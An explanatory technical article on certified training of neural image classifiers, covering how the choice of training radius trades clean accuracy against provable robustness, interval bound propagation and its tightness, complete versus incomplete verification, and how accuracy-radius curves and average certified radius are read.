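# Choosing the training radius in certified training, and how certified accuracy falls with radius

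## What are the training radius, the evaluation radius and the accuracy-radius curve?

Certified training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers so far, so that a program can afterwards prove that some of their predictions are stable, meaning that no change to the input below a stated size alters the predicted class. Researchers developed it because ordinary networks are easy to fool with an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the predicted class. Random noise of the same size rarely flips the class, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so we learn little about the worst case by testing a network on noisy images.

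The training radius is the perturbation size used in the training loss, after any initial phase in which that size increases from zero. The evaluation radius is the perturbation size used after training to count the predictions that are provably stable. The two radii are often equal but don't have to be. A larger training radius lowers clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

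### Perturbation balls and the usual radii

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image contains every image whose values each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

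Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but researchers quote $\ell_\infty$ radii for values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets the red, green and blue values of every pixel each move up or down independently by as much as 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range.

The usual $\ell_\infty$ evaluation radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, uses exactly these five. Two of them, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, were already the headline radii in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018). The MNIST radii are much larger than the others and not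 far below a hard limit of 0.5. At that radius, the ball around every image contains the same uniform mid-grey image, so no classifier can be robustly correct on images from two different classes.

For $\ell_2$, the smallest radius is usually 36/255. *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025), for example, gives results at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. These radii aren't comparable with $\ell_\infty$ radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 allows a shift of 36 steps of 1/255 in one value, or about 0.65 of a step in all of them at once. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255 excludes the 36-step shift but includes a shift of 2 steps in every value, so neither ball contains the other.

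### Bounding the worst loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training image. Nobody can compute that loss exactly for a network of useful size, so there are two ways to approximate it. Adversarial training searches the ball for a bad point, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps to raise the loss and clips the result back into the ball after each step. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss, because the search can miss the worst point. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight for which 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points found no misclassified image within a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search found one, which the network labelled a two.

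Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. If the bound is low enough to rule out a wrong label, no attack inside the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

The bound behind most current methods is also the crudest, interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces the single input by a box, one interval per input value, and pushes the box through the network layer by layer. Describe the box by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$; at the input, $\mu$ is the image and every entry of $r$ equals $\epsilon$. An affine layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

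$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. The absolute values are there because in the worst case every input moves in whichever direction hurts, and the sign of a weight only decides which direction that is. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP just applies it to the two ends of each interval: $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

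At the output there is an interval for each logit (the raw score of a class). IBP then assembles the worst-case logits, taking the lower end for the true class and the upper end for every other class. If the true class still has the highest score, the prediction is provably stable over the whole ball. The training loss of Gowal and colleagues mixes the two kinds of score:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y).$$

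Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ the true class, $z$ the logits on the clean image and $\hat z(\epsilon)$ the worst-case logits. The first term is the clean loss and the second is the certified loss. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, so training begins on clean images alone, and Gowal and colleagues gradually lower it to 1/2. At $\epsilon = 0$ the two losses are equal.

A single neuron with weights $(2, -1)$, no bias, and input $(0.5,\ 0.3)$ shows the effect of the radius. If each input coordinate can change by up to $\epsilon$, the neuron's value before the ReLU is bounded by an interval with centre $2(0.5) - 0.3 = 0.7$ and half-width $(2+1)\epsilon = 3\epsilon$. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) write this interval as $w^\top x \pm \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. In this example, the neuron's output after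 the ReLU is the logit of the true class, and the only rival class has a constant logit of 0.3.

| $\epsilon$ | Interval before ReLU | After ReLU | Worst-case logits (true, rival) | Certified loss | Total loss, $\kappa = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.7, 0.7] | [0.7, 0.7] | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | [0.4, 1.0] | [0.4, 1.0] | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.644 | 0.579 |
| 0.3 | [−0.2, 1.6] | [0, 1.6] | 0, 0.3 | 0.854 | 0.684 |

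Only $\epsilon$ differs between the three rows. The prediction is certified at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but not at $0.3$, and certification stops where $0.7 - 3\epsilon = 0.3$, at about $\epsilon = 0.133$. This is the input's certified radius, the largest radius at which a correct prediction is provably stable. A misclassified input has certified radius zero by convention.

The interval is exact for a single neuron, but the bounds become loose when later layers combine intervals as if they were unrelated. For example, if a hidden neuron $h$ lies in $[0.4, 1.0]$, the true class has logit $2h$ and the rival has logit $h$, then the true class always scores higher by at least 0.4. But bounding the logits separately gives a worst case of 0.8 for the true class and 1.0 for the rival, so the proof fails. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the logits first and bounding the difference $h$ directly,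 but this works only at the last layer, and the looseness from earlier layers remains.

### Incomplete and complete verification

IBP is an incomplete verifier. When it fails to prove a prediction stable, either a real adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose, and the result doesn't show which. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves stability or produces a counterexample. The usual methods are mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, which splits a hard case into easier ones and bounds each. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice every complete verifier runs with a time limit, and researchers count inputs left unresolved at the limit as not certified.

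Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves stable within the evaluation radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an attack can miss. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, describes both bounds. The gap between them depends heavily on how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certify 63.61% for a network trained with SABR, an IBP-based method, and the network keeps 65.56% under their attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within two points. A network they trained with PGD keeps 72.41% under attack, but its certified accuracy is roughly zero, an extrapolation from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two,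 but nobody can prove it.

The choice of verifier can also change a network's certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues verified their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks with both IBP and mixed-integer programming. At 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of test images and mixed-integer programming 32.04%; at 2/255, the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%. The gap is wider for newer methods that rely less on IBP in training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the published results for MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with the loss under attack. At 2/255, incomplete verification certifies 51.35% and complete verification 63.24%. This gap of about twelve points is larger than the difference between most rival methods at that radius, so a certified accuracy means little unless the verifier is also known.

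Complete verification is slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours in total to verify the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. With a limit of 100 seconds, they needed 208 hours, and the final comparison came out the same.

Lipschitz networks need very little extra computation for the proof. Such a network has a known constant $L$ that caps how fast its outputs can change with the input. For the $\ell_2$ norm, a correct prediction whose logit exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $M$ is stable within a radius of $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$, which can be computed from one forward pass. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 90/255, so the input counts as certified at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255. The training radius $\epsilon$ sets a target margin. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss that drops to zero once the margin reaches $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$.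 Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Its noise level plays a role similar to that of the training radius, and its guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

### Curve, envelope and front

The accuracy-radius curve shows the certified accuracy of one trained network, under one verifier, as a function of the evaluation radius. It starts at clean accuracy, because at radius zero there is nothing to prove, and it never rises, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. The curve steps down at the certified radius of each correctly classified test input. For example, four inputs with certified radii 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a curve that is at 75% up to 0.1, 50% up to 0.2, 25% up to 0.5 and zero beyond. The area under this curve is 0.2, which equals the mean of the four radii. Some papers report this mean as a single score, the average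 certified radius (ACR). A Lipschitz network gives the whole curve at once. A verifier that handles one radius at a time needs a series of runs to find each input's certified radius, with each run halving the interval that can contain that radius.

Papers often plot the envelope of several accuracy-radius curves, which looks just like a single curve. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes at training radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and tested all twelve networks at evaluation radii from 0 to 0.45. Each faint line in their plot is the accuracy-radius curve of one network. The bold line for each size is an envelope. It shows the best accuracy that any of the four training radii achieved at each evaluation radius, so it lies on or above all the curves for that size.

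Their table of best results combines IBP networks with different training radii. At an evaluation radius of 0.1, the best network has a training radius of 0.2, with 98.94% clean and 97.77% certified accuracy. The entries at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all have a training radius of 0.4 and a clean accuracy of 98.34%, so they are presumably one network, with certified accuracies of 95.52%, 91.95% and 85.12%. A curve that starts at 98.94% and runs through all four certified accuracies therefore doesn't describe any single network in the table.

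The same mistake leads to a much larger error on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues report certified accuracies for SABR of 63.61% at 2/255 and 35.34% at 8/255. These results come from two networks, tuned separately for the two radii, with clean accuracies of 77.86% and 52.71%. The 28-point difference in certified accuracy therefore doesn't show how much a single network loses as the radius grows. Most of it is already present on unperturbed images, where the second network is 25 points less accurate.

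The trade-off front instead fixes the evaluation radius and plots certified accuracy against clean accuracy, with one point for each trained configuration. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, and the front consists of the configurations that no other dominates. Kaulen and colleagues list two SABR configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy and one with 80.15% and 64.44%. Neither dominates the other, but both dominate the result in the original SABR publication, 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy. The two new configurations differ by only 0.33 points in certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to half a point as noise because they saw standard deviations that large when they retrained with different random seeds.

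| | Evaluation radius | Network | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-radius curve | varies | one, fixed along with its training radius | certified accuracy against evaluation radius |
| Envelope | varies | the best of several at each radius | certified accuracy against evaluation radius |
| Trade-off front | fixed | varies, along with its training settings | certified accuracy against clean accuracy |

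All points on a front share the same evaluation radius, but their training radii can differ. Kaulen and colleagues let their search scale the training radius up or down as well as tune the learning rate, $\kappa$ and the other settings, so two neighbouring points on a front with evaluation radius 2/255 may come from networks with different training radii.

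## What happens to accuracy when the training radius grows?

As the training radius grows, a network can be certified against larger perturbations, but its clean accuracy falls. Part of this fall would occur even without certification, because some patterns in the data are so faint that a perturbation as large as the training radius can erase them, and a network that withstands such perturbations can't rely on them. The rest occurs because training must also keep the bounds tight, which rules out many otherwise useful networks.

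### An example with two features

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and each input has two features. Feature $x_1$ equals $y$ for 90% of inputs and $-y$ for the other 10%. Feature $x_2$ is always $0.1y$, so its sign always matches the label, but its magnitude is a tenth of $x_1$'s. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius $\epsilon$ can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$.

Below a radius of 0.1, the classifier $\text{sign}(x_2)$ is right on every input, because no perturbation can bring $x_2$ to zero. At a radius of 0.1 or more, perturbations can move both the input $(1, 0.1)$, with label $+1$, and the input $(1, -0.1)$, with label $-1$, to $(1, 0)$. A classifier can give that point only one label, so the best choice is the label of the more common input, which is the sign of $x_1$. No classifier can therefore have more than 90% certified accuracy at these radii. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1)$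 reaches this limit for radii up to almost 1, and its clean accuracy is also 90%.

Training on the worst-case loss switches from one feature to the other abruptly. Take a linear classifier with score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and non-negative weights. After the worst perturbation, the score in favour of the true label is

$$\pm w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 - \epsilon(w_1 + w_2),$$

with a plus sign where $x_1$ agrees with the label and a minus sign where it doesn't. The weight $w_2$ contributes $(0.1 - \epsilon)w_2$ in both cases. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.1, any weight on $x_2$ makes the worst case worse for every single input, so training pushes $w_2$ to zero. Raising the training radius from 0.09 to 0.11 therefore costs ten points of clean accuracy.

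A compromise between the two extremes is to set $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2$ just above 10, so that $x_2$ slightly outweighs $x_1$ when they disagree. Clean accuracy is then 100%. The certified radius of an input is its clean score divided by $w_1 + w_2$. For $w_2 = 11$, this gives $2.1/12 = 0.175$ for the 90% of inputs where the features agree and $0.1/12$, or about 0.008, for the other 10%. As $w_2$ falls towards 10, the two radii approach $2/11$ (about 0.18) and zero.

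| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.15 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{sign}(x_2)$ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $\text{sign}(x_1 + 11x_2)$ | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| $\text{sign}(x_1)$ | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At an evaluation radius of 0.15, the compromise is better than $\text{sign}(x_1)$ because it has the same certified accuracy and ten points more clean accuracy. But training on the worst-case loss alone at radius 0.15 does not produce it, because that loss penalises any use of $x_2$. Adding a clean term to the loss helps, since each unit of $w_2$ raises every unperturbed score by 0.1. The ten-point drop at this radius is therefore due to the training loss. From a radius of 0.2, any classifier that certifies the common inputs must lose those ten points. The ball around $(1, 0.1)$ then contains $(1, -0.1)$, so a classifier that is provably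 right around the first input must be wrong on the second even without a perturbation.

Real images have many features of different strengths, so clean accuracy should decline gradually as the training radius exceeds the strength of one feature after another.

### The extra cost of interval bounds

For a linear classifier the interval bound is exact, so the example loses no accuracy to making robustness provable. Adding a second layer can make the bound loose, because IBP treats the intervals of the hidden neurons as unrelated. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) derives the conditions a network must meet for the bound to be exact.

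Their theory is about deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without ReLUs. Two such layers applied to an input box of half-width $\epsilon$ give two different output boxes. The smallest box that contains every reachable output has half-widths $|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and IBP gives $|W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}$. In the first expression, positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the second they can't. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the first half-width to the second, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For example, take

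$$W^{(1)} = W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)}W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}| = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This network simply doubles each input. The true half-width of each output is $2\epsilon$, but IBP gives $4\epsilon$, so the tightness is 0.5.

IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. This is a severe restriction. If no weight is zero, the paths through any one hidden neuron determine the sign of each input's effect on each output, and the sign of each path is the sign of the weight going in times the sign of the weight coming out. All the signs are therefore fixed by one sign per input and one per output. For $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100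 when $d = 10$. Any two outputs must respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. Among three classes, at least two would have scores that always rise and fall together.

Zero weights can make IBP bounds tighter. For example, if $W^{(1)}$ is the identity matrix, IBP is exact for any $W^{(2)}$, but then the first layer leaves its input unchanged. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

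Ordinary networks start far from this condition. With random Gaussian weights, the tightness of a two-layer linear network is proportional to one over the square root of its width. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training counteracts this. Under certain conditions on how the two matrix products change with the weights, a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the certified and clean losses can't lower tightness. The theorem doesn't quantify the change in tightness, so we have to look at their experiments for the effect of the radius.

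These experiments use ReLU networks, which behave like linear ones in a small enough neighbourhood of an input, and tightness is defined in that neighbourhood. Mao and colleagues trained copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (nearly 13/255) and evaluated each at its own training radius. Tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98 under IBP training, but barely changed under PGD training. The tight networks had much lower clean accuracy, and their certified accuracy was also lower up to a radius of 0.005 (about 1.3/255). The gain in provability outweighed the loss of accuracy only at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above.

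Mao and colleagues' comparison of five training methods on a four-layer network shows the same reversal. They took the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications and measured the rest themselves. COLT is a certified training method that doesn't use IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak regulariser.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 |
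|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | – | 0.001 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as the networks' bounds get tighter. At 2/255 the tightest network also has the lowest certified accuracy, more than ten points below IBP-R, but at 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest. Very tight bounds bring little benefit at the small radius because a complete verifier can prove a good deal about networks with looser bounds, which it apparently can't do at the large radius. This fits the results of Gowal and colleagues, whose IBP-trained networks gained about six points from complete verification at 2/255 and only half a point at 8/255.

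The table also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost to robust training in general and how much to provability. PGD training isn't designed to make networks provably robust, yet its clean accuracy drops by about 12 points between 2/255 and 8/255. IBP's is lower than PGD's by a further 18 points at 2/255 and 27 at 8/255. Tightness can't be assumed to explain that whole gap, since the two methods differ in other ways, but training for provability clearly loses a lot of accuracy, and the loss grows with the radius.

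Tightness depends on the size of the box that training sends through the network, which in most IBP training equals the training radius. SABR uses a smaller box, and when Mao and colleagues varied the two separately, tightness changed with box size rather than training radius.

If tightness limits what a network can fit, the effect should be visible on the training data. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then declined, even though a deeper network should be able to fit more. It rose steadily as width increased from half to 16 times the standard, but with diminishing returns. On the CIFAR-10 test set, a bigger network recovered very little of the certified accuracy lost at a larger radius. Doubling the width of an IBP-trained seven-layer network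 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

### Other relaxations

IBP is a convex relaxation, a method that bounds a network's outputs by replacing the exact set of reachable values with a larger, simpler set. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, asked whether training with such methods falls further behind adversarial training as the radius grows. They compared adversarial training with four convex relaxations. These included COAP (the convex outer adversarial polytope), which has much tighter bounds than IBP, and Fast-IBP, a faster variant of IBP from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021).

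They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, rather than a verifier, so their results show how well the networks withstand attack but don't count the robustness that certified training makes provable. They also tested each network only at its own training radius. The table gives the difference from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, in percentage points, calculated from their error rates.

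| | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAP, clean accuracy | −17 | −31 | −49 |
| COAP, accuracy under attack | −4.9 | −10.3 | −7.7 |
| Fast-IBP, clean accuracy | −19 | −26 | −30 |
| Fast-IBP, accuracy under attack | −9.8 | −7.9 | +2.3 |

The clean-accuracy gap widens with the radius for both methods. Under attack, Fast-IBP's gap shrinks and then reverses, while COAP's is wider at 4/255 than at 8/255, perhaps because adversarial training also does poorly at 8/255, with only about 30% accuracy under attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues report that the gap grows steadily with the radius, but their evidence comes mostly from experiments with COAP and $\ell_2$ perturbations. In those experiments, COAP's deficit under attack on CIFAR-10 rises from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. Fast-IBP does no better than guessing at 72/255.

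On MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the order of the methods is different again. COAP has tighter bounds than plain IBP but loses much more clean accuracy as the radius grows. Its clean accuracy is 99.0% at a radius of 0.1, 97.4% at 0.2, 89.0% at 0.3 and 26.3% at 0.4. IBP also starts at 99.0% but still has 96.7% at 0.4, and it withstands attacks at that radius better than adversarial training does. Tighter bounds can be the better choice at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COAP beats all the IBP-based methods under attack, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* describes 2/255 as a special case where training with pure linear relaxations gives lower errors than IBP.

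De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable for an input if the bounds on its value before the ReLU lie on both sides of zero, so it may be on or off depending on the perturbation. The neuron in the previous section's worked example becomes unstable as the radius grows, because its bounds go from 0.4 and 1.0 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to −0.2 and 1.6 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Relaxations are much looser for unstable neurons. If the relaxed set is so large that it crosses the ideal decision boundary, the network is trained to resist perturbations that can't occur. In the two-feature example, this is like asking for a radius of 0.08 and getting the effect of 0.12, which makes the network discard $x_2$ unnecessarily.

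The researchers found more unstable neurons at larger radii, both on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic data. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. Unstable neurons probably don't fully explain the loss of accuracy with IBP, because networks trained with IBP at a large radius have very tight bounds. These networks seem to lose accuracy mainly because of the restrictions on the weights that make the bounds tight.

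The synthetic data consist of points on two concentric spheres, one per class, which let De Bartolomeis and colleagues vary the distance between the classes. This isn't possible with photographs. Moving the spheres closer together at a fixed training radius widened the gap between COAP and adversarial training, much as raising the training radius did. The effect of a training radius therefore depends on how far apart the classes are, and the same radius can reduce accuracy slightly on one dataset and severely on another.

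### How large the loss is on image benchmarks

The 2018 experiments of Gowal and colleagues show how much the datasets differ. On MNIST, where they used training radii from 0.1 to 0.4, the larger radii reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The clean error was 0.65% with standard training, 1.06% for the best network trained at 0.2 and 1.66% for the best one trained at 0.4. Training at 0.4, close to the hard limit of 0.5, therefore lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

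COAP lost far more accuracy in the same experiments. Its clean error was 1.08% at a training radius of 0.1, 3.22% at 0.2 and 13.52% at 0.3. These figures agree well with the later results of De Bartolomeis and colleagues.

On colour photographs, however, IBP training greatly reduces clean accuracy. Standard training on CIFAR-10 gave a clean error of 16.66%, and IBP training raised it to 29.84% for a radius of 2/255 and 50.51% for 8/255. The radii used in training were actually 10% larger than these values. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, IBP training at even 1/255 gave 16% clean accuracy, compared with 51% for standard training, and could certify only about 6% of the images. Adversarial training at the same radius kept clean accuracy at 48%, so hardly any of the loss under IBP was due to features that the perturbations could erase.

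Training methods have improved since then, mostly at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several of them in 2026, including MTL-IBP. The following table compares two of their MTL-IBP results with the IBP results from 2018, converting errors to accuracies.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean, IBP 2018 | Certified, IBP 2018 | Clean, MTL-IBP 2026 | Certified, MTL-IBP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for 2/255 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
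| for 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

Between 2018 and 2026, certified accuracy rose by 14.5 points at 2/255 but by only 3.2 points at 8/255, while clean accuracy rose by 9.7 and 4.7 points respectively. The gap in certified accuracy between the two radii therefore grew from 18 points to 29. Kaulen and colleagues describe progress at larger radii as stalled. This fits the tightness explanation, because newer methods gain by loosening the restriction on the weights, and there is much less room to do that at 8/255.

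The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different network architectures and verifiers. The 2026 figures are also somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in this field. They tuned the training radius too, so the 2/255 and 8/255 in the table are evaluation radii and only roughly match the radii used in training.

Beyond a radius of 8/255, accuracy has less room to fall. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reports CIFAR-10 results at 16/255 for three training methods, with clean accuracies between 28% and 37% and certified accuracies between 21% and 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

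Each CIFAR-10 pair above comes from a network evaluated at its own radius, so the figures don't show how one network's accuracy changes as the evaluation radius grows, or how a larger training radius affects accuracy at a fixed evaluation radius. They do give some bounds, because a network's certified accuracy starts at its clean accuracy and never rises as the evaluation radius grows. The MTL-IBP network for 8/255 must therefore certify between 35.27% and 54.18% of test images at 2/255, at least ten points below the 64.54% certified by the network tuned for that radius. At 8/255, the network for 2/255 could certify anything from 0% to 64.54%. It very probably certifies less than 35.27%, but that is a guess based on how these networks are trained.

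Settling the matter would require a table with a row for each training radius and a column for each evaluation radius. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues, De Bartolomeis and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all report only the diagonal, where the two radii are equal. Researchers in randomized smoothing publish full tables, with the noise level in place of the training radius, following the layout of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). On ImageNet, raising the noise level from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy from 67% to 44% but raises certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 from zero to 33%, according to figures reproduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

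## What shape does one network's accuracy-radius curve take?

The distribution of certified radii over the test inputs fixes the shape of a network's accuracy-radius curve. At any radius $r$ above zero, the height of the curve is the share of the $n$ test inputs whose certified radius $R_i$ is at least $r$:

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula leaves out $r = 0$ because misclassified inputs have radius zero by convention and would count as certified there. Just above zero, only correctly classified inputs count, so the curve starts at clean accuracy.

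*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a training method for randomized smoothing, splits the uncertified share $1 - A(r)$ into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, which is the same at every radius. The other is the share that it classifies correctly but with a certified radius below $r$. This second share starts at zero and accounts for the whole fall of the curve.

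The formula assumes that each input has a single certified radius, with a proof at every smaller radius and none at any larger one. For IBP this follows from the certified margin, the worst-case lead of the true class over the closest other class. According to *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023), the margin changes continuously with the radius and is strictly monotone, so it can cross zero only once. A complete verifier with a time limit can violate the assumption by running out of time on an image at 2/255 but succeeding on it at 3/255. The proof at 3/255 also covers the smaller ball, so the image should count as certified at both radii.

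The slope of the curve shows where the certified radii lie. If 20% of test inputs have certified radii between 2/255 and 3/255, the curve drops by 20 percentage points between those radii. It stays flat over any range that contains no input's certified radius.

### Ten test images and two networks

Suppose two networks classify the same ten test images, with radii measured in units of 1/255. Network A misclassifies two images and has certified radii of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 on the other eight. Network B misclassifies five and has a certified radius of 8 on each of the other five.

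| Evaluation radius | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Network B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Network A's curve falls in small steps, while network B's is flat up to 8 and then drops to zero. A leads by ten points at a radius of 2, the two are level at 3, and B then leads up to 8, where it is 30 points ahead. Just past 8, A leads again because it has one image still certified. Comparing the networks at only one radius would therefore favor A at 2/255 but B at 8/255.

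The two networks also fail for different reasons. At a radius of 8, A fails to certify eight images. It misclassifies two of them and classifies the other six correctly, but with too small a certified radius. B fails to certify five images, all of which it misclassifies. B's curve therefore can't rise at any radius up to 8 unless B classifies more clean images correctly, while A could certify up to six more images at a radius of 8 if its certified radii were larger.

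### The area under the curve

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) credits the average certified radius (ACR) to Zhai and colleagues. To see why this mean of the $R_i$ equals the area under the accuracy-radius curve, write each radius as an integral:

$$R_i = \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r]\,dr.$$

The integrand is 1 from zero up to $R_i$ and 0 after that, so the integral is just the length $R_i$. Averaging over all inputs and swapping the sum and the integral gives

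$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r]\,dr = \int_0^\infty A(r)\,dr.$$

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) derive the same identity using integration by parts in *REaaS*, a paper on robust image encoders offered as a cloud service.

For network A, the radii add up to 34, so the ACR is 3.4. The area gives the same number when we add the strips between the steps:

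$$0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 2(0.3) + 2(0.2) + 0.1 = 3.4.$$

Network B's curve is a rectangle with height 0.5 and width 8, so its ACR is 4.0. By this measure B is the better network even though it misclassifies half the images, which is one reason to be cautious about using ACR as a score.

Larger radii on some inputs don't always raise the ACR, because each newly misclassified input counts as a radius of zero. If B misclassified two more images, its three remaining radii of 8 would give an ACR of 2.4, well below A's. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* describes the same effect in randomized smoothing, where more noise increases some certified radii but also causes more errors.

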